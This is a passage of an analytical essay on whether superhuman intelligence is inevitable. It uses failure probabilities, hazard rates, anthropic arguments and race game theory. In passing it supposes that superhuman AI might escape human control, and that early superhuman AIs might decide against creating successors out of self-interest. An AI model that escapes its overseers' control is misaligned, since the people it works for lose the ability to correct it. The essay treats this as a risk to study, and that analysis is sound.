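Engineers call the same problem common-cause failure. They often install several copies of a vital part so that one can take over when another breaks. In the NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, Jones (2025) explains that adding copies cannot bring the chance of total failure below the chance of a common-cause failure.

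Jones reports that common causes typically account for about a tenth of all failures. Suppose a pump has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and a tenth of that chance comes from something that would disable every pump at once. If the pumps failed independently, three would all fail one time in a million. With the common cause, all three fail about one time in a thousand, and a fourth pump would make almost no difference. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has also found from experience that common-cause failures are a significant reason why safety systems at nuclear plants are unavailable.

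The backup power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant worked until a single event disabled most of it. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes how the earthquake of March 2011 cut off the plant's outside power and the emergency diesel generators started within about a minute, as designed. About forty minutes later the tsunami began to arrive, flooding generators, batteries and electrical panels. Five of the six reactor units lost alternating-current power within five minutes. One generator at the sixth unit survived because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood, and workers later connected it to a neighbouring unit as well. An extra generator with the same design and location as the ones that failed would have flooded too.

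Jones therefore recommends parts with different technologies, makers, power supplies and locations. Even these can fail together if an outside event is big enough or if they share a weakness. The routes to superhuman intelligence use different technologies, but they have several things in common.

### What all the routes need

Safety engineers also draw fault trees, diagrams that show how events combine to cause an accident. At an OR gate, any one of the events below is enough, while at an AND gate all of them have to happen. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2017) contains such a tree for a disaster caused by superhuman AI. The creation of the first self-improving AI is an OR gate, whose branches are several new designs, whole brain emulation and anything the tree leaves out. But an AND gate joins this step to another condition, that self-improvement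 can produce superintelligence at all.

Emulation also has an AND gate, because it requires all three of scanning, reconstruction and simulation. If each stage independently had an 80 per cent chance of success, the whole route would have a 51 per cent chance. Barrett and Baum put no probabilities in their tree because they consider many of them highly uncertain.

All five routes require that minds far above ours are possible. There is no known reason for a ceiling at the human level, so this condition deserves a high probability, but it still limits the probability of arrival. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey of 67 experts on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The experts typically thought it 90 per cent likely that such minds are possible in principle and 73 per cent likely that one will ever exist. Someone who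 gives the possibility 90 per cent can't consistently give the arrival more than that, however many ways of building a digital mind they can list. The figures don't carry over to superhuman intelligence, which need not be conscious, and the survey probably attracted people who take digital minds seriously.

Uncertainty about how hard the problem is can link the routes' chances of success even if the routes have no physical connection. Suppose we are equally likely to live in an easy world, where each route has a 90 per cent chance, or a hard one, where each has a 10 per cent chance. Each route still has a 50 per cent chance overall, as before, but the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 67 per cent, rather than the 94 per cent it would be if the routes were independent. If one route fails, we probably live in the hard world, and the chance of the next succeeding falls from 50 per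 cent to 18. This weakens the claim that if one way of creating superhuman intelligence fails, another will succeed. How much it does so depends on why the first one failed. If AI stalled because intelligence above ours is extraordinarily difficult to design, we should expect less of emulated and enhanced human designers too. If it stalled because developers ran out of text to train on, we would learn very little about whether enhancing embryos would work.

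Every route also requires an economy that can train, fund and equip researchers for decades. The risk of an earlier catastrophe was one consideration behind the experts' forecasts in Caviola and Saad's survey. A large nuclear war could destroy both fertility clinics and chip factories. After a milder collapse, people might still be able to choose among a few embryos, since this requires far less industry than training the largest AI systems. But the gains from this are small, and the repeated selection that might lead to superhuman people still depends on years of stem-cell research.

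### Hardware, energy and tests

Three of Vinge's four routes depend on better computer hardware, and he described how hardware progress might end. Engineers would fail to automate the design of ever more complicated chips, so performance would level off. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". Vinge thought people would probably regard this as a golden age, although it would also be the end of progress.

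Suppose each of Vinge's four routes has a 50 per cent chance overall of producing superhuman intelligence, and the three that depend on computers all need a condition that has a 60 per cent chance of holding. The chance that at least one of those three succeeds is just under 60 per cent. Genetic enhancement, which does not need the condition, raises the total to about 80 per cent. A fourth computer route in its place would add less than a quarter of a percentage point, leaving the total just under 60 per cent. Most of the gain from having several routes therefore comes from genetic enhancement, which is also the slowest of them.

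A shared condition limits the total in this way only if the routes need it, and AI may not strictly need better hardware. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the effective computing power available for AI grows about tenfold a year. Each year, chips become 1.5 times better for the money, investment in them grows by a factor of 2.5, and better algorithms triple what the same chips can do. If progress came from algorithms alone, a thousandfold gain would take a little over six years instead of three. In practice it would probably take longer, since researchers test new algorithms by running experiments that also use a lot of computing power.

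Energy is a similar case. AI might demand more electricity, chips and suitable sites than anyone can supply, and an emulated brain would also need a very large computer, at least at first. The shortage would hardly affect efforts to raise human intelligence through fertility clinics. Genewein and colleagues list this shortage among seven possible bottlenecks on the way to superhuman AI. Two others, the shortage of good training data and the limits of neural networks, also apply mainly to AI. Having several routes gives real protection against bottlenecks that affect some routes much more than others.

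Two more items on the list could also affect biology. Research may get harder as people use up the easy discoveries, which happens in medicine as much as in computing. Developers also need tests that can tell a superhuman system from an even better one, and nobody knows how to write these for general intelligence. Geneticists would have the same problem after a few rounds of selection, because their scores come from tests that rank ordinary people.

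Some routes also overlap so much that counting them separately is misleading. One participant in *SRG 4*, the reading group on Bostrom's book, objected that the paths are few and "not independent". On this view, organisations and enhanced humans have little room to improve, so only AI and emulation have a realistic chance. Another participant answered that a team of people with ever better AI has no upper limit. The objector replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. That seems right, so such an organisation would not be much of a backup if AI failed.

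Emulation is more separate, but it still relies partly on machine learning. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats it as a pathway independent of advances in machine learning, with different technical bottlenecks. That is fair for scanning, which involves physical work, such as slicing a brain, that better language models don't replace. But tracing the neurons in the images depends heavily on machine learning. If machine learning stalled, emulation could continue, but brain maps would remain very expensive.

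### Would a ban on AI leave the other routes open?

Political permission is harder to classify, because a government can forbid one route and subsidise another. A law against training large AI systems would not apply to embryo selection, which falls under medical law if any law covers it. Barrett and Baum added review boards to their fault tree, with the power to stop risky projects or cut off their funding, and allowed for a board to affect each branch differently. A board might easily stop an AI modelled partly on the brain, which could require a large dedicated project, but have much less influence over one that emerged from networks already in use.

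An AI ban would threaten brain emulation more than genetic enhancement. A limit on computing power would affect both AI and emulation, even if lawmakers meant it only for AI. Bostrom pointed out that emulation research could produce brain-inspired AI well before anyone had emulated a whole brain, so a government determined to prevent superhuman AI would have a reason to restrict that research too. If voters feared being ruled by cleverer beings, rather than by machines in particular, they might want to ban genetic enhancement as well.

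On the other hand, closing one route could improve the prospects of another, because money and talent could move to it. This substitution is the best reason to think that the simple formula might give too low a figure. Suppose AI and embryo selection each have a 50 per cent chance of success. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75 per cent. Now suppose that if AI fails, so much money moves into genetics that embryo selection's chance rises to 70 per cent, while if AI succeeds, it falls to 30 per cent. Embryo selection's overall chance is still 50 per cent, but the chance that at least one route succeeds rises to 85 per cent.

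Substitution is easiest between similar projects. Genewein and colleagues think researchers may work harder on new AI designs if enlarging present systems stops working, and the same engineers could do much of that work on the same machines. Moving to genetics would be harder. Investors could move their money, but AI chips are of limited use to a fertility clinic, and few AI engineers know how to grow an egg from a stem cell.

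The 2014 reading group discussed a deliberate shift of this kind. One participant wanted to know how efficiently money could speed up repeated embryo selection, since much more intelligent people might be able to solve problems such as the dangers of AI, but did not want to take any money from the small AI safety budget. Others doubted that cleverer people would make the world safer, or warned that many people would denounce any group that funded embryo selection. A ban on AI might bring genetics both more money and more opponents, and it is hard to say which would matter more.

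### Help from one route to another

Progress on one route can also help the others. Vinge expected this of AI and intelligence amplification, and Genewein and colleagues expected it of their four pathways within AI.

This help makes strong superhumanity more likely, but it doesn't change the chance that at least one route succeeds, because the enhanced researchers arrive only if one route has already succeeded. Suppose genetic enhancement has a 50 per cent chance of producing people who are superhuman in a weak sense, and AI has a 40 per cent chance of becoming strongly superhuman without their help and a 60 per cent chance with it. The possibility of help raises AI's overall chance from 40 per cent to 50, but the chance that at least one of the routes succeeds is 70 per cent with or without it.

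Putting the two overall chances, 50 per cent each, into the formula for independent routes gives 75 per cent. This is too high because the routes tend to fail together: if enhancement fails, there are no enhanced people to help develop AI. The more the routes help each other, the less accurate the formula becomes.

Partial progress is different because it can help other routes before any route has succeeded. Better software for tracing neurons makes emulation more likely even if AI never reaches the human level. This raises the chance of at least one success, but it also makes emulation more dependent on AI research.

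### Success at what?

A critic can object that the argument so far treats every route as leading to the same result, although "superhuman intelligence" means something different on each. Even if the total were 94 per cent, it would be the chance that at least one of four rather different things happens, and each of them would still have only a 50 per cent chance.

The differences between the routes could matter a great deal. *What does a future dominated by AI imply?* points out that the phrase in its title could describe a world run by machine-learning software, a world run by emulated brains, or one in which humans stay in power and gradually upgrade themselves. Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he came to fear that enhancing individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". He thought a mind built from scratch might even be kinder than one with our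 evolutionary history.

The calculation also has to apply the same standard for success to every route, and the standard can change without anyone noticing. A large university already counts as superhuman by a loose standard, which makes the total probability 100 per cent whatever happens to the other routes. Even very successful genetic enhancement might not meet a strict one. A participant in *SRG 4* imagined a person far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann. Given time to study, such a person might master any field better than its present experts, but nobody has time to study every field, so this person might never outperform the best humans across nearly all intellectual work.

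Far fewer routes qualify if the standard for superintelligence is high. Bostrom judged that biological enhancement would at best produce relatively weak forms of superintelligence, and that brain-computer interfaces were unlikely to produce it at all. He expected better networks and organisations mainly to help with other research. That leaves AI and brain emulation as the main routes to the strongest forms, and both depend on computers.

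Bostrom answered the objection by arguing that a mind superhuman in any one way, whether through speed, numbers or quality, could eventually develop the technology to create the other kinds. If so, even routes that first produce a weaker form would eventually lead to strong superhumanity, so it matters less which route succeeds first.

For this to work, strong superhumanity has to be possible, and weakly superhuman minds have to be clever enough to design it. Being better than us might not be enough. Another member of the reading group imagined a wasp far superior to every other wasp in all intellectual activities, which still could not build a simple computer, let alone a greater mind. Humans are much better placed, since we already build computers and can pass on what we learn. But nobody has shown that a slightly better human, or a much faster one, could design a mind that is better in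 kind. The weakly superhuman minds would also have to want a successor and have the freedom and resources to build one.

These requirements form another shared condition. Suppose AI has a 50 per cent chance of reaching strong superhumanity directly, and three other routes each have a 50 per cent chance of reaching the weak kind. Suppose also that there is a 60 per cent chance that weakly superhuman minds, if they exist, can and will create strongly superhuman ones. If all these chances are independent, the chance of strong superhumanity is 76 per cent. More routes to the weak kind could not raise it above 80 per cent.

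## Does "eventually" make arrival certain?

Having several routes to superhuman intelligence does not make it certain, but people who think it inevitable can also appeal to time. They can argue that even if the chance of it arriving in any given year is small, people who keep trying for long enough will surely succeed, just as someone who keeps rolling a die will eventually roll a six. This argument doesn't depend on any particular route or date.

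### How a small yearly chance adds up

The hazard rate of an event is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard rate is a steady h, the chance that the event happens within t years is

1 − (1 − h)^t

The formula for independent routes also applies to independent years. If the chance of arrival is 1 per cent each year, the cumulative chance passes 50 per cent after 69 years and 99 per cent after 459. Even at one in a million a year, it passes 99 per cent after about 4.6 million years.

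But the die example assumes that the odds are the same on every roll and that the player can keep rolling forever. The yearly chance of reaching superhuman intelligence could shrink, or something could make reaching it permanently impossible.

### If the chance fades

Suppose the hazard rate starts at 2 per cent and falls by a fiftieth each year, to 1.96 per cent, then 1.92, and so on. The yearly chances add up to 0.02/0.02, or 1, over an infinite future. When small yearly chances have a finite total H, the chance that the event ever happens is about 1 − exp(−H), where exp is the exponential function. Here H is 1, so the chance is about 63 per cent, however long we wait.

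An event can still be certain to happen eventually if its chance fades each year. This is the case if the hazard rate is 1 in 50 in the first year, 1 in 51 in the second, 1 in 52 in the third and so on, because the yearly rates add up to a total that grows without limit. After fifty years this rate has fallen to 1 per cent, and the rate in the previous example has fallen to 0.7 per cent. Nobody could tell from fifty years of failure which rate applied, although the one in the previous example leaves a 37 per cent chance that the event never happens.

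The yearly chance of success might fall because people lose interest, have already tried the promising ideas, or become fewer in the field. Any of these can stop progress short of the goal, even without a ban. We should also lower our estimate of the chance as failures accumulate. Suppose we think it 80 per cent likely that humans are able to create superhuman intelligence, with a steady 2 per cent chance of success each year if they are. After a century of failure, we should lower the 80 per cent to about 35, and our estimate of the next year's chance from 1.6 per cent to 0.7. However long people keep trying, the overall chance of success can never exceed the original 80 per cent.

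### If something else comes first

A permanent stop is an event or arrangement after which superhuman intelligence is never created. Let its yearly chance be e. If h and e are small and steady, the chance that neither has happened after t years is (1 − h − e)^t. Multiplying this by h for each year, and adding up the results, gives the chance that arrival comes first:

h/(h + e)

If h is 1 per cent and e is 0.1 per cent, arrival comes first 91 per cent of the time. If h and e are equal, it comes first 50 per cent of the time.

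The formula doesn't contain t. Dividing both rates by ten would make the wait ten times longer but leave the odds the same, so having plenty of time doesn't help if the danger lasts just as long. The odds depend only on how likely arrival is each year compared with a permanent stop, which puts slow routes such as genetic enhancement at a disadvantage.

### What the conditions do to the word "inevitable"

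In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) generalized the argument from time. His technological completion conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not "effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. Where you pour determines which parts fill first, but the whole box fills if you keep pouring. On this view, even a neglected technology gets developed, because progress elsewhere eventually makes it easy.

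Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. One is that a technology is physically possible but so difficult that nobody ever masters it. He thinks that needing a long series of feasible steps would delay a technology but not prevent it. To stay out of reach forever, it would have to be something like an enormously complex system that fails unless every part is right, and whose parts engineers can't test separately. Every other technology leading to the same result would also have to stay out of reach. Present-day AI is nearly the opposite, since developers improve it by trial and error and a model with many flaws still works.

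The other possibility, which is harder to dismiss, is that research continues but people never develop a technology they could have developed. Sand spreads into the corners of a box on its own, but researchers need money and usually have to obey the law. Bostrom adds that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. A civilisation could learn how to build a superhuman mind and choose not to, and the conjecture would still be true.

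Chalmers's qualification "absent defeaters" allows for such cases. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. He chose this narrow definition because it would be nearly trivial to claim that a Singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war or a shortage of energy. Motivational defeaters arise when people don't want to create such systems, or when others stop them. Chalmers thought motivational defeaters the most likely, though he thought active prevention might not work indefinitely. Machines could have such motives too, since the first AIs cleverer than us might decide that creating successors was not in their interests.

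The claim that superhuman intelligence will arrive if there are no defeaters is substantive. Landgrebe and Smith, for example, would deny it of machines under any circumstances. But accepting the claim is not enough to predict that superhuman intelligence will arrive. Similarly, a student may be bound to graduate unless she drops out or falls seriously ill, but her parents cannot conclude that she will graduate until they know how likely those things are. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that humans might destroy themselves first, Chalmers answered "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and said he was happy with the limited conclusion. Anyone who calls the arrival inevitable without that condition has to show that defeaters are extremely unlikely.

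Leaving out the date weakens the claim further. Hanson objected that Chalmers's conclusion was too weak to be significant, because rising IQ scores (about three points a decade) and cultural development would alone produce intelligence far beyond ours, given enough time. Chalmers replied that his conclusion was about the next few centuries, and that the IQ trend might add only 90 points in 300 years. That reply depends on a time limit, so someone who says only "eventually" can't use it.

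### What could end the wait for good

Human extinction would permanently prevent superhuman intelligence from arriving, unless superhuman intelligence caused it. Estimates of the probability of extinction are few and poor. Bostrom reports that in 1996 the philosopher John Leslie gave humanity a 30 per cent chance of dying out within five centuries. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster, with no time limit, below 25 per cent. He warns that such figures may be too high on average, since people who think the danger is severe are more likely to write books about it. Leslie's estimate also relies partly on the doomsday argument, a disputed way of predicting humanity's future from our place among all the humans who will ever live.

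The best-known recent estimate is from the philosopher Toby Ord, who in 2020 put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) calls the figure "very rough" and says it covers both extinction and a permanent collapse of civilisation. Ord asked readers to treat his numbers as right only to an order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* raises the worry that people may anchor on them too strongly anyway.

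Ord's total also includes catastrophes caused by AI, which he gave a chance of about one in ten. Many of these would happen only after superhuman intelligence had arrived, so they would not have prevented it. Excluding the AI catastrophes leaves a risk of about 7 per cent a century.

| Estimate | Yearly chance e | Arrival comes first if h is 1% | Arrival comes first if h is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
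| Leslie, 1996: 30% in 500 years | 0.07% | 93% | 58% |
| Ord, 2020: one in six in 100 years | 0.18% | 85% | 35% |
| Ord without AI: about 7% in 100 years | 0.08% | 93% | 57% |

These percentages are rougher than they look. If the yearly chance in the last row is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the 93 per cent could be anything from 57 to 99. The rates may also change over time. Bostrom suggests that the risk of extinction might fall once people live in self-sustaining space colonies, which would improve the odds of arrival.

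The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 to estimate such risks more systematically. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the tournament brought together experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The organisers hoped the two groups would persuade each other, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that they did not converge. According to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent.

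Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, found that 5 of 157 forecasters gave human extinction by 2100 a probability of exactly zero, and that 10 of 161 did so for extinction through nuclear war, though nobody can be that sure. The superforecasters also gave an average probability of only 9.7 per cent to advances in AI that later happened, while the experts gave 24.6 per cent. This is a reason not to trust a good short-term record too far, though it doesn't show that the superforecasters were wrong about nuclear war.

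A collapse of civilisation would permanently prevent superhuman intelligence only if nobody could ever rebuild. Bostrom finds it hard to imagine a plausible collapse that people survive but can never recover from. We might have used up the most easily mined coal and ore, but survivors would inherit a great deal of refined metal and probably some of our books.

In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 9 per cent chance that, at some point before 2100, a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Such a catastrophe could delay superhuman intelligence by a thousand years without preventing it, unless humanity died out during the delay. If the risk of extinction stayed at 0.1 per cent a year, a thousand years without research would cut the 91 per cent calculated above to about 33 per cent. But humans survived natural hazards for a very long time before they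 had modern weapons, so the risk in a simpler society would probably be much lower. At 0.001 per cent a year, the same delay would cut the figure only to 90 per cent.

Bostrom argues that even if civilisation kept collapsing and recovering, the cycle would probably end, because each round has some chance of leading to extinction or to a breakthrough to a much more advanced condition. Unless that chance shrinks towards zero fast enough, the cycle will end in one of these two ways with probability one.

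The remaining candidate is a lasting world order that forbids the work. According to Bostrom, enough people would have to turn against further development, and the ban would have to reach every country and underground movement and stay in force for tens of thousands of years. It also could not depend on tools that would themselves transform humanity, such as worldwide mind control. A government enforcing a ban on superhuman intelligence would have a similar problem, because it would be tempted to use very capable machines to look for violations.

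Setting aside whether states could agree on such a ban, suppose it had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing each year. It would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000 years. The argument from time therefore also counts against permanent bans. A ban could last for ever if its yearly chance of failing fell fast enough, perhaps because each generation found it more natural than the last. Even if it didn't fall that fast, the ban could still prevent arrival by lasting until humanity died out for some other reason.

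### Two ways for AI to level off

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity might survive AI into four "survival stories". In two of them, extremely powerful AI never arrives, either because the science proves too difficult (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). In the other two, it arrives but either has no goal that requires destroying us or is under reliable human control.

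People who expect a technical plateau often argue that larger language models will not learn to plan, or that developers will run out of human text to train them on. Cappelen and his co-authors reply that such obstacles may matter for the next few decades but matter less over millennia. This is fair, but the plateau they discuss would keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, which they define as being able to threaten human survival. They think millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and industry might be enough for that. AI could therefore get past their plateau and still level off before it became superhuman, which makes a plateau that prevents only superhuman intelligence more plausible than theirs.

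For a cultural plateau, they consider bans of increasing severity. The mildest would permit today's systems and forbid more powerful ones, but that line would be hard to draw. A stricter ban would cover all machine learning, and the strictest would outlaw programming languages. They suggest that humanity might adopt a ban after careful reflection, because AI systems argued for it, or after a serious accident. Accidents terrible enough to persuade everyone are less likely than small ones, which are unpersuasive. They acknowledge that none of their examples of societies learning from accidents has shaped a technology for a thousand years.

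To show how the stories combine, they assign odds on behalf of several imaginary people. A "moderate optimist" gives the technical plateau a 50 per cent chance and, if it fails, the cultural plateau another 50. Extremely powerful AI then has a 25 per cent chance of arriving. For a "pessimist", who gives each plateau 10 per cent, the figure is 81 per cent, and for a "strong optimist", who gives each 90 per cent, it is 1 per cent. They offer these numbers as illustrations, but even someone who thinks both plateaus unlikely, like the pessimist, may have to accept a 19 per cent chance that such AI never comes.

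Neither plateau would necessarily be permanent. The authors are concerned with the next few thousand years, and AI research could resume after that. Biological research might also produce superhuman intelligence if AI had failed to or was illegal. The strictest ban would make that much harder, though, because geneticists need computers to work out polygenic scores.

### Does being human count as evidence?

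All these possible stops are events in the world. In *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, Pereira (2017) instead argues from the fact that we find ourselves human that superhuman AI will probably never exist.

Suppose 95 per cent of people carry one variant of a gene and 5 per cent carry another. If you know which variant you have, but not which is more common, you should bet that yours is. Pereira argues that you should likewise treat your present experience as a random sample of all the conscious experience there will ever be. He gives more weight to minds with more experience, because otherwise the huge number of animals would make it surprising to be human. He also argues that if people create one AI far beyond human intelligence, many more will probably follow, and these minds will have most of the conscious experience that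 ever exists. A random sample would then probably not be human, and since yours is, he concludes that such a future is unlikely.

Others besides Pereira have raised the idea that machines might come to dominate in this way. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that if civilisations commonly build machine intelligences that outlast them, a randomly chosen observer might be more likely to be artificial than biological.

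Pereira gives no figures, but the argument can change probabilities greatly. Two futures might seem equally likely, one in which all experience is human and another in which 99.9 per cent of it belongs to machines. Being human is a thousand times more likely in the first, so the fact that we are human lowers the probability of the second from 50 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

An obvious reply is that the machines don't exist yet, so we could not have been among them. Pereira answers with an example of Leslie's, in which three people receive an emerald in one century and 5,000 others receive one in a later century. If you have an emerald but don't know which century you are in, you should bet on the later one. If everyone bet on the earlier one, 5,000 people would lose and three would win. But in this example the 5,000 are certain to exist at some point, and we are trying to find out whether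 the machines ever will.

That difference is central to *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum, 2000). Olum discusses the doomsday argument, which has the same structure. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie and Bostrom reason that this was certain with heads and had a 1 per cent chance with tails, so heads is now 99 per cent likely. Olum objects that tails also gave you a hundred times as many chances to exist. The two effects cancel, leaving heads at 50 per cent. Likewise, if a future full of machines offers a thousand times as many chances to exist, this cancels the thousandfold lower probability of being human in that future.

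Olum uses the self-indication assumption, which also came up in connection with the evolution of intelligence. Awkwardly, people who rely on it alone will strongly prefer any theory that fills the universe with observers, as Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) point out in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* rejects the assumption and concludes that critics of the doomsday argument need a different reply.

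In Olum's example, a nearby star probably exploded some time ago, but its light has not yet reached us. We firmly resolve to colonise space if and only if the star exploded. Colonisation would lead to an enormous number of future people. By doomsday reasoning, we are unlikely to be among the first tiny fraction of all people, so our resolution makes it less likely that the star exploded. Olum considers this ridiculous. Pereira's argument leads to the same kind of conclusion if we resolve to create billions of superhuman minds instead of colonising space.

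Giving up all reasoning that treats us as typical observers would be rash. *The Noonday Argument* (2021) notes that in a large enough universe, observers like us exist somewhere even if our theories about that universe are wrong. Without some assumption that we are typical, our observations could not tell us which theory is right. But the paper also describes the doomsday argument as exceptionally contentious.

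Brewer and his co-authors argue that being a conscious human is only "weak evidence" that humans are a large share of all conscious beings. In a similar example, Alice knows that she was born in Wales but knows nothing about how its population compares with that of the United States. If she first considers every split between the two equally likely, learning where she was born raises the probability that Wales is larger from 50 to 75 per cent. That change is modest, but the same method still counts heavily against a future in which machines dominate. The probability of any given split changes in proportion to the human share, so a future in which humans have a thousandth of the experience becomes a thousand times less likely relative to one in which they have all of it.

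Even if Pereira's sampling rule is correct, it is evidence only against a future full of conscious machines. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious* uses similar reasoning to conclude instead that advanced AI will exist but will not be conscious. Pereira considers this possibility but rejects Searle's argument for it, and notes that even Searle's view would allow a conscious machine built more like a brain. But superhuman intelligence doesn't require consciousness. Suppose three futures are equally likely: no superhuman machines, unconscious ones, and conscious ones with nearly all the experience there will ever be. Finding ourselves human nearly rules out the third, but this lowers the chance that superhuman machines will exist only from 67 per cent to 50.

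## Would competition defeat any attempt to stop?

A worldwide ban is the only permanent stop that people might choose, but Vinge thought competition would defeat it. In his 1993 essay, he argued that every advance in automation brings such a compelling economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He therefore concluded that if the Singularity can happen, it will.

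Vinge infers what everyone will do from what would happen to a country that gave up AI alone. Such a country may well lose out to its rivals. But rivals might still stop together, as they have with a few earlier technologies, and Vinge didn't show that they couldn't.

### How rivalry selects technologies

The political scientist Allan Dafoe has described a mechanism, military-economic adaptationism, that could support Vinge's claim. Societies differ in the technologies they use and in how they organise themselves around them. Those that become richer or stronger as a result may conquer their neighbours, outgrow them or inspire them to copy. After enough rounds of this, the technologies that bring wealth and military power are everywhere, whatever individual rulers, inventors and citizens wanted. For example, if a king refuses on principle to buy cannon, a neighbour who has them may depose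 him.

Dafoe thinks the force of competition depends on several conditions, most importantly the scale at which one looks. People's choices can make a large difference to which technologies succeed over a few years in a single company or country, but competition leaves fewer options over long periods and across many rival states. Rivalry must also be fierce enough that those who abstain suffer for it, and the technology must actually strengthen whoever adopts it.

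Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that when countries compete more strongly, their leaders are more willing to adopt policies that speed up the use of new technology, because they fear attack or coercion by countries that already have it. But most states import their technology, so this is mainly an argument about how inventions spread, and nobody has yet built a superhuman intelligence for others to copy. Governments that race to build one are acting on a forecast of its advantages, and they could change their minds about that more easily than about a weapon a neighbour already has.

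Superhuman AI might also fail Dafoe's test of strengthening its owner, because a machine that nobody can control is no use to the country that built it. Competition could still lead developers to build such a machine, even if none of them would have chosen to, because each earlier model may bring its developer money and power.

Competition does much less to drive the slower routes. A government that neglects AI might fall behind within a year or two, but one that neglects embryo selection would lose nothing until its rivals' selected children grew up. Few leaders will feel much pressure to match an advantage that is decades away, though rivalry could still favour genetic enhancement over a century.

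### When racing is each side's best move

Game theory shows more exactly when competition defeats restraint. Suppose two countries, A and B, must decide whether to race towards superhuman AI or hold back. Winning the race is worth 10 points and losing it is worth 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth an average of 5 points to each. If both hold back, they keep the benefits of existing AI and avoid the drawbacks of racing, which is worth 7 points to each. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

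| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 7, 7 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by racing and 7 by holding back. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's best move whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 5, although both would have got 7 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the situation in which Vinge's argument works best.

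*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out a table of this kind as the reasoning behind calls to race, and then disputes it. Only the order of the payoffs matters for the dilemma, not their exact size. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result with a formula:

security = own capability − ψ × rival's capability

where ψ measures how strong the rivalry is. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure by this measure. If safety work slows down progress, each country will therefore do less of it than would be best for the world.

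But the formula leaves the danger of AI out of "security", so countries following it neglect that danger. It also implies that both countries can slow down without becoming less secure, if ψ is 1 and they give up the same amount of capability.

### When restraint becomes stable

Now suppose that superhuman AI might escape human control, and that each country would then lose 40 points, whichever one built it. The chance of this is 10 per cent if one country races and 15 per cent if both do, because a close race leaves less time to be careful. Each country's expected loss is therefore 4 points if one races and 6 if both do. Subtracting these losses from the earlier payoffs gives a different table.

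| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 7, 7 | −4, 6 |
| A races | 6, −4 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, with 7 points instead of 6. If B races, A should still race, because −1 is better than −4. There are therefore two stable outcomes, in which both hold back or both race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) calls this a trust dilemma, and argues that it describes a race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does.

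A's best choice depends on t, the probability it assigns to B holding back. Holding back is worth 7t − 4(1 − t) to A, and racing is worth 6t − (1 − t). Holding back is better if t is above 75 per cent.

A needs less confidence as the race becomes more dangerous. In the next table, the other payoffs stay the same and a second racer always adds five percentage points to the risk.

| Chance that a lone race ends in disaster | Confidence in the rival that A needs |
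|---|---|
| 7.5% | 100% |
| 10% | 75% |
| 15% | 50% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 30% | 25% |

When the chance of disaster is below 7.5 per cent, racing is again A's best move, however trustworthy B is. If A is sure that B is racing, even a 30 per cent chance of disaster isn't enough reason to hold back, because most of the danger then exists whatever A does, and A may as well try to win. Somebody can therefore sincerely believe that AI might kill everyone and still help to build it.

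The more A fears defeat, the more confidence it needs in its rival. If losing the race counts as −10 instead of 0, A needs 89 per cent confidence rather than 75 when the risk of a lone race is 10 per cent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind a rival. Officials could do so without being reckless if they feared the rival more than the machine, or doubted that the rival would keep its word.

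A's own behaviour also affects t, since B will be less willing to hold back if it sees A racing. *Against racing to AGI* makes this one of its main objections to racing. If an adviser tells A to race because B is bound to, that advice may help cause B to race.

Inspections can raise t, and *The Manhattan Trap* points out that they don't have to be perfect. In this model, inspections that made A 80 per cent sure of B would be enough if the risk of disaster were 10 per cent, but not if it were 8 per cent, because A would then need to be 94 per cent sure. Two governments with the same inspectors could therefore reach opposite decisions if they disagreed slightly about how dangerous AI is. That fits the paper's claim that political will is a bigger obstacle than inspection technology.

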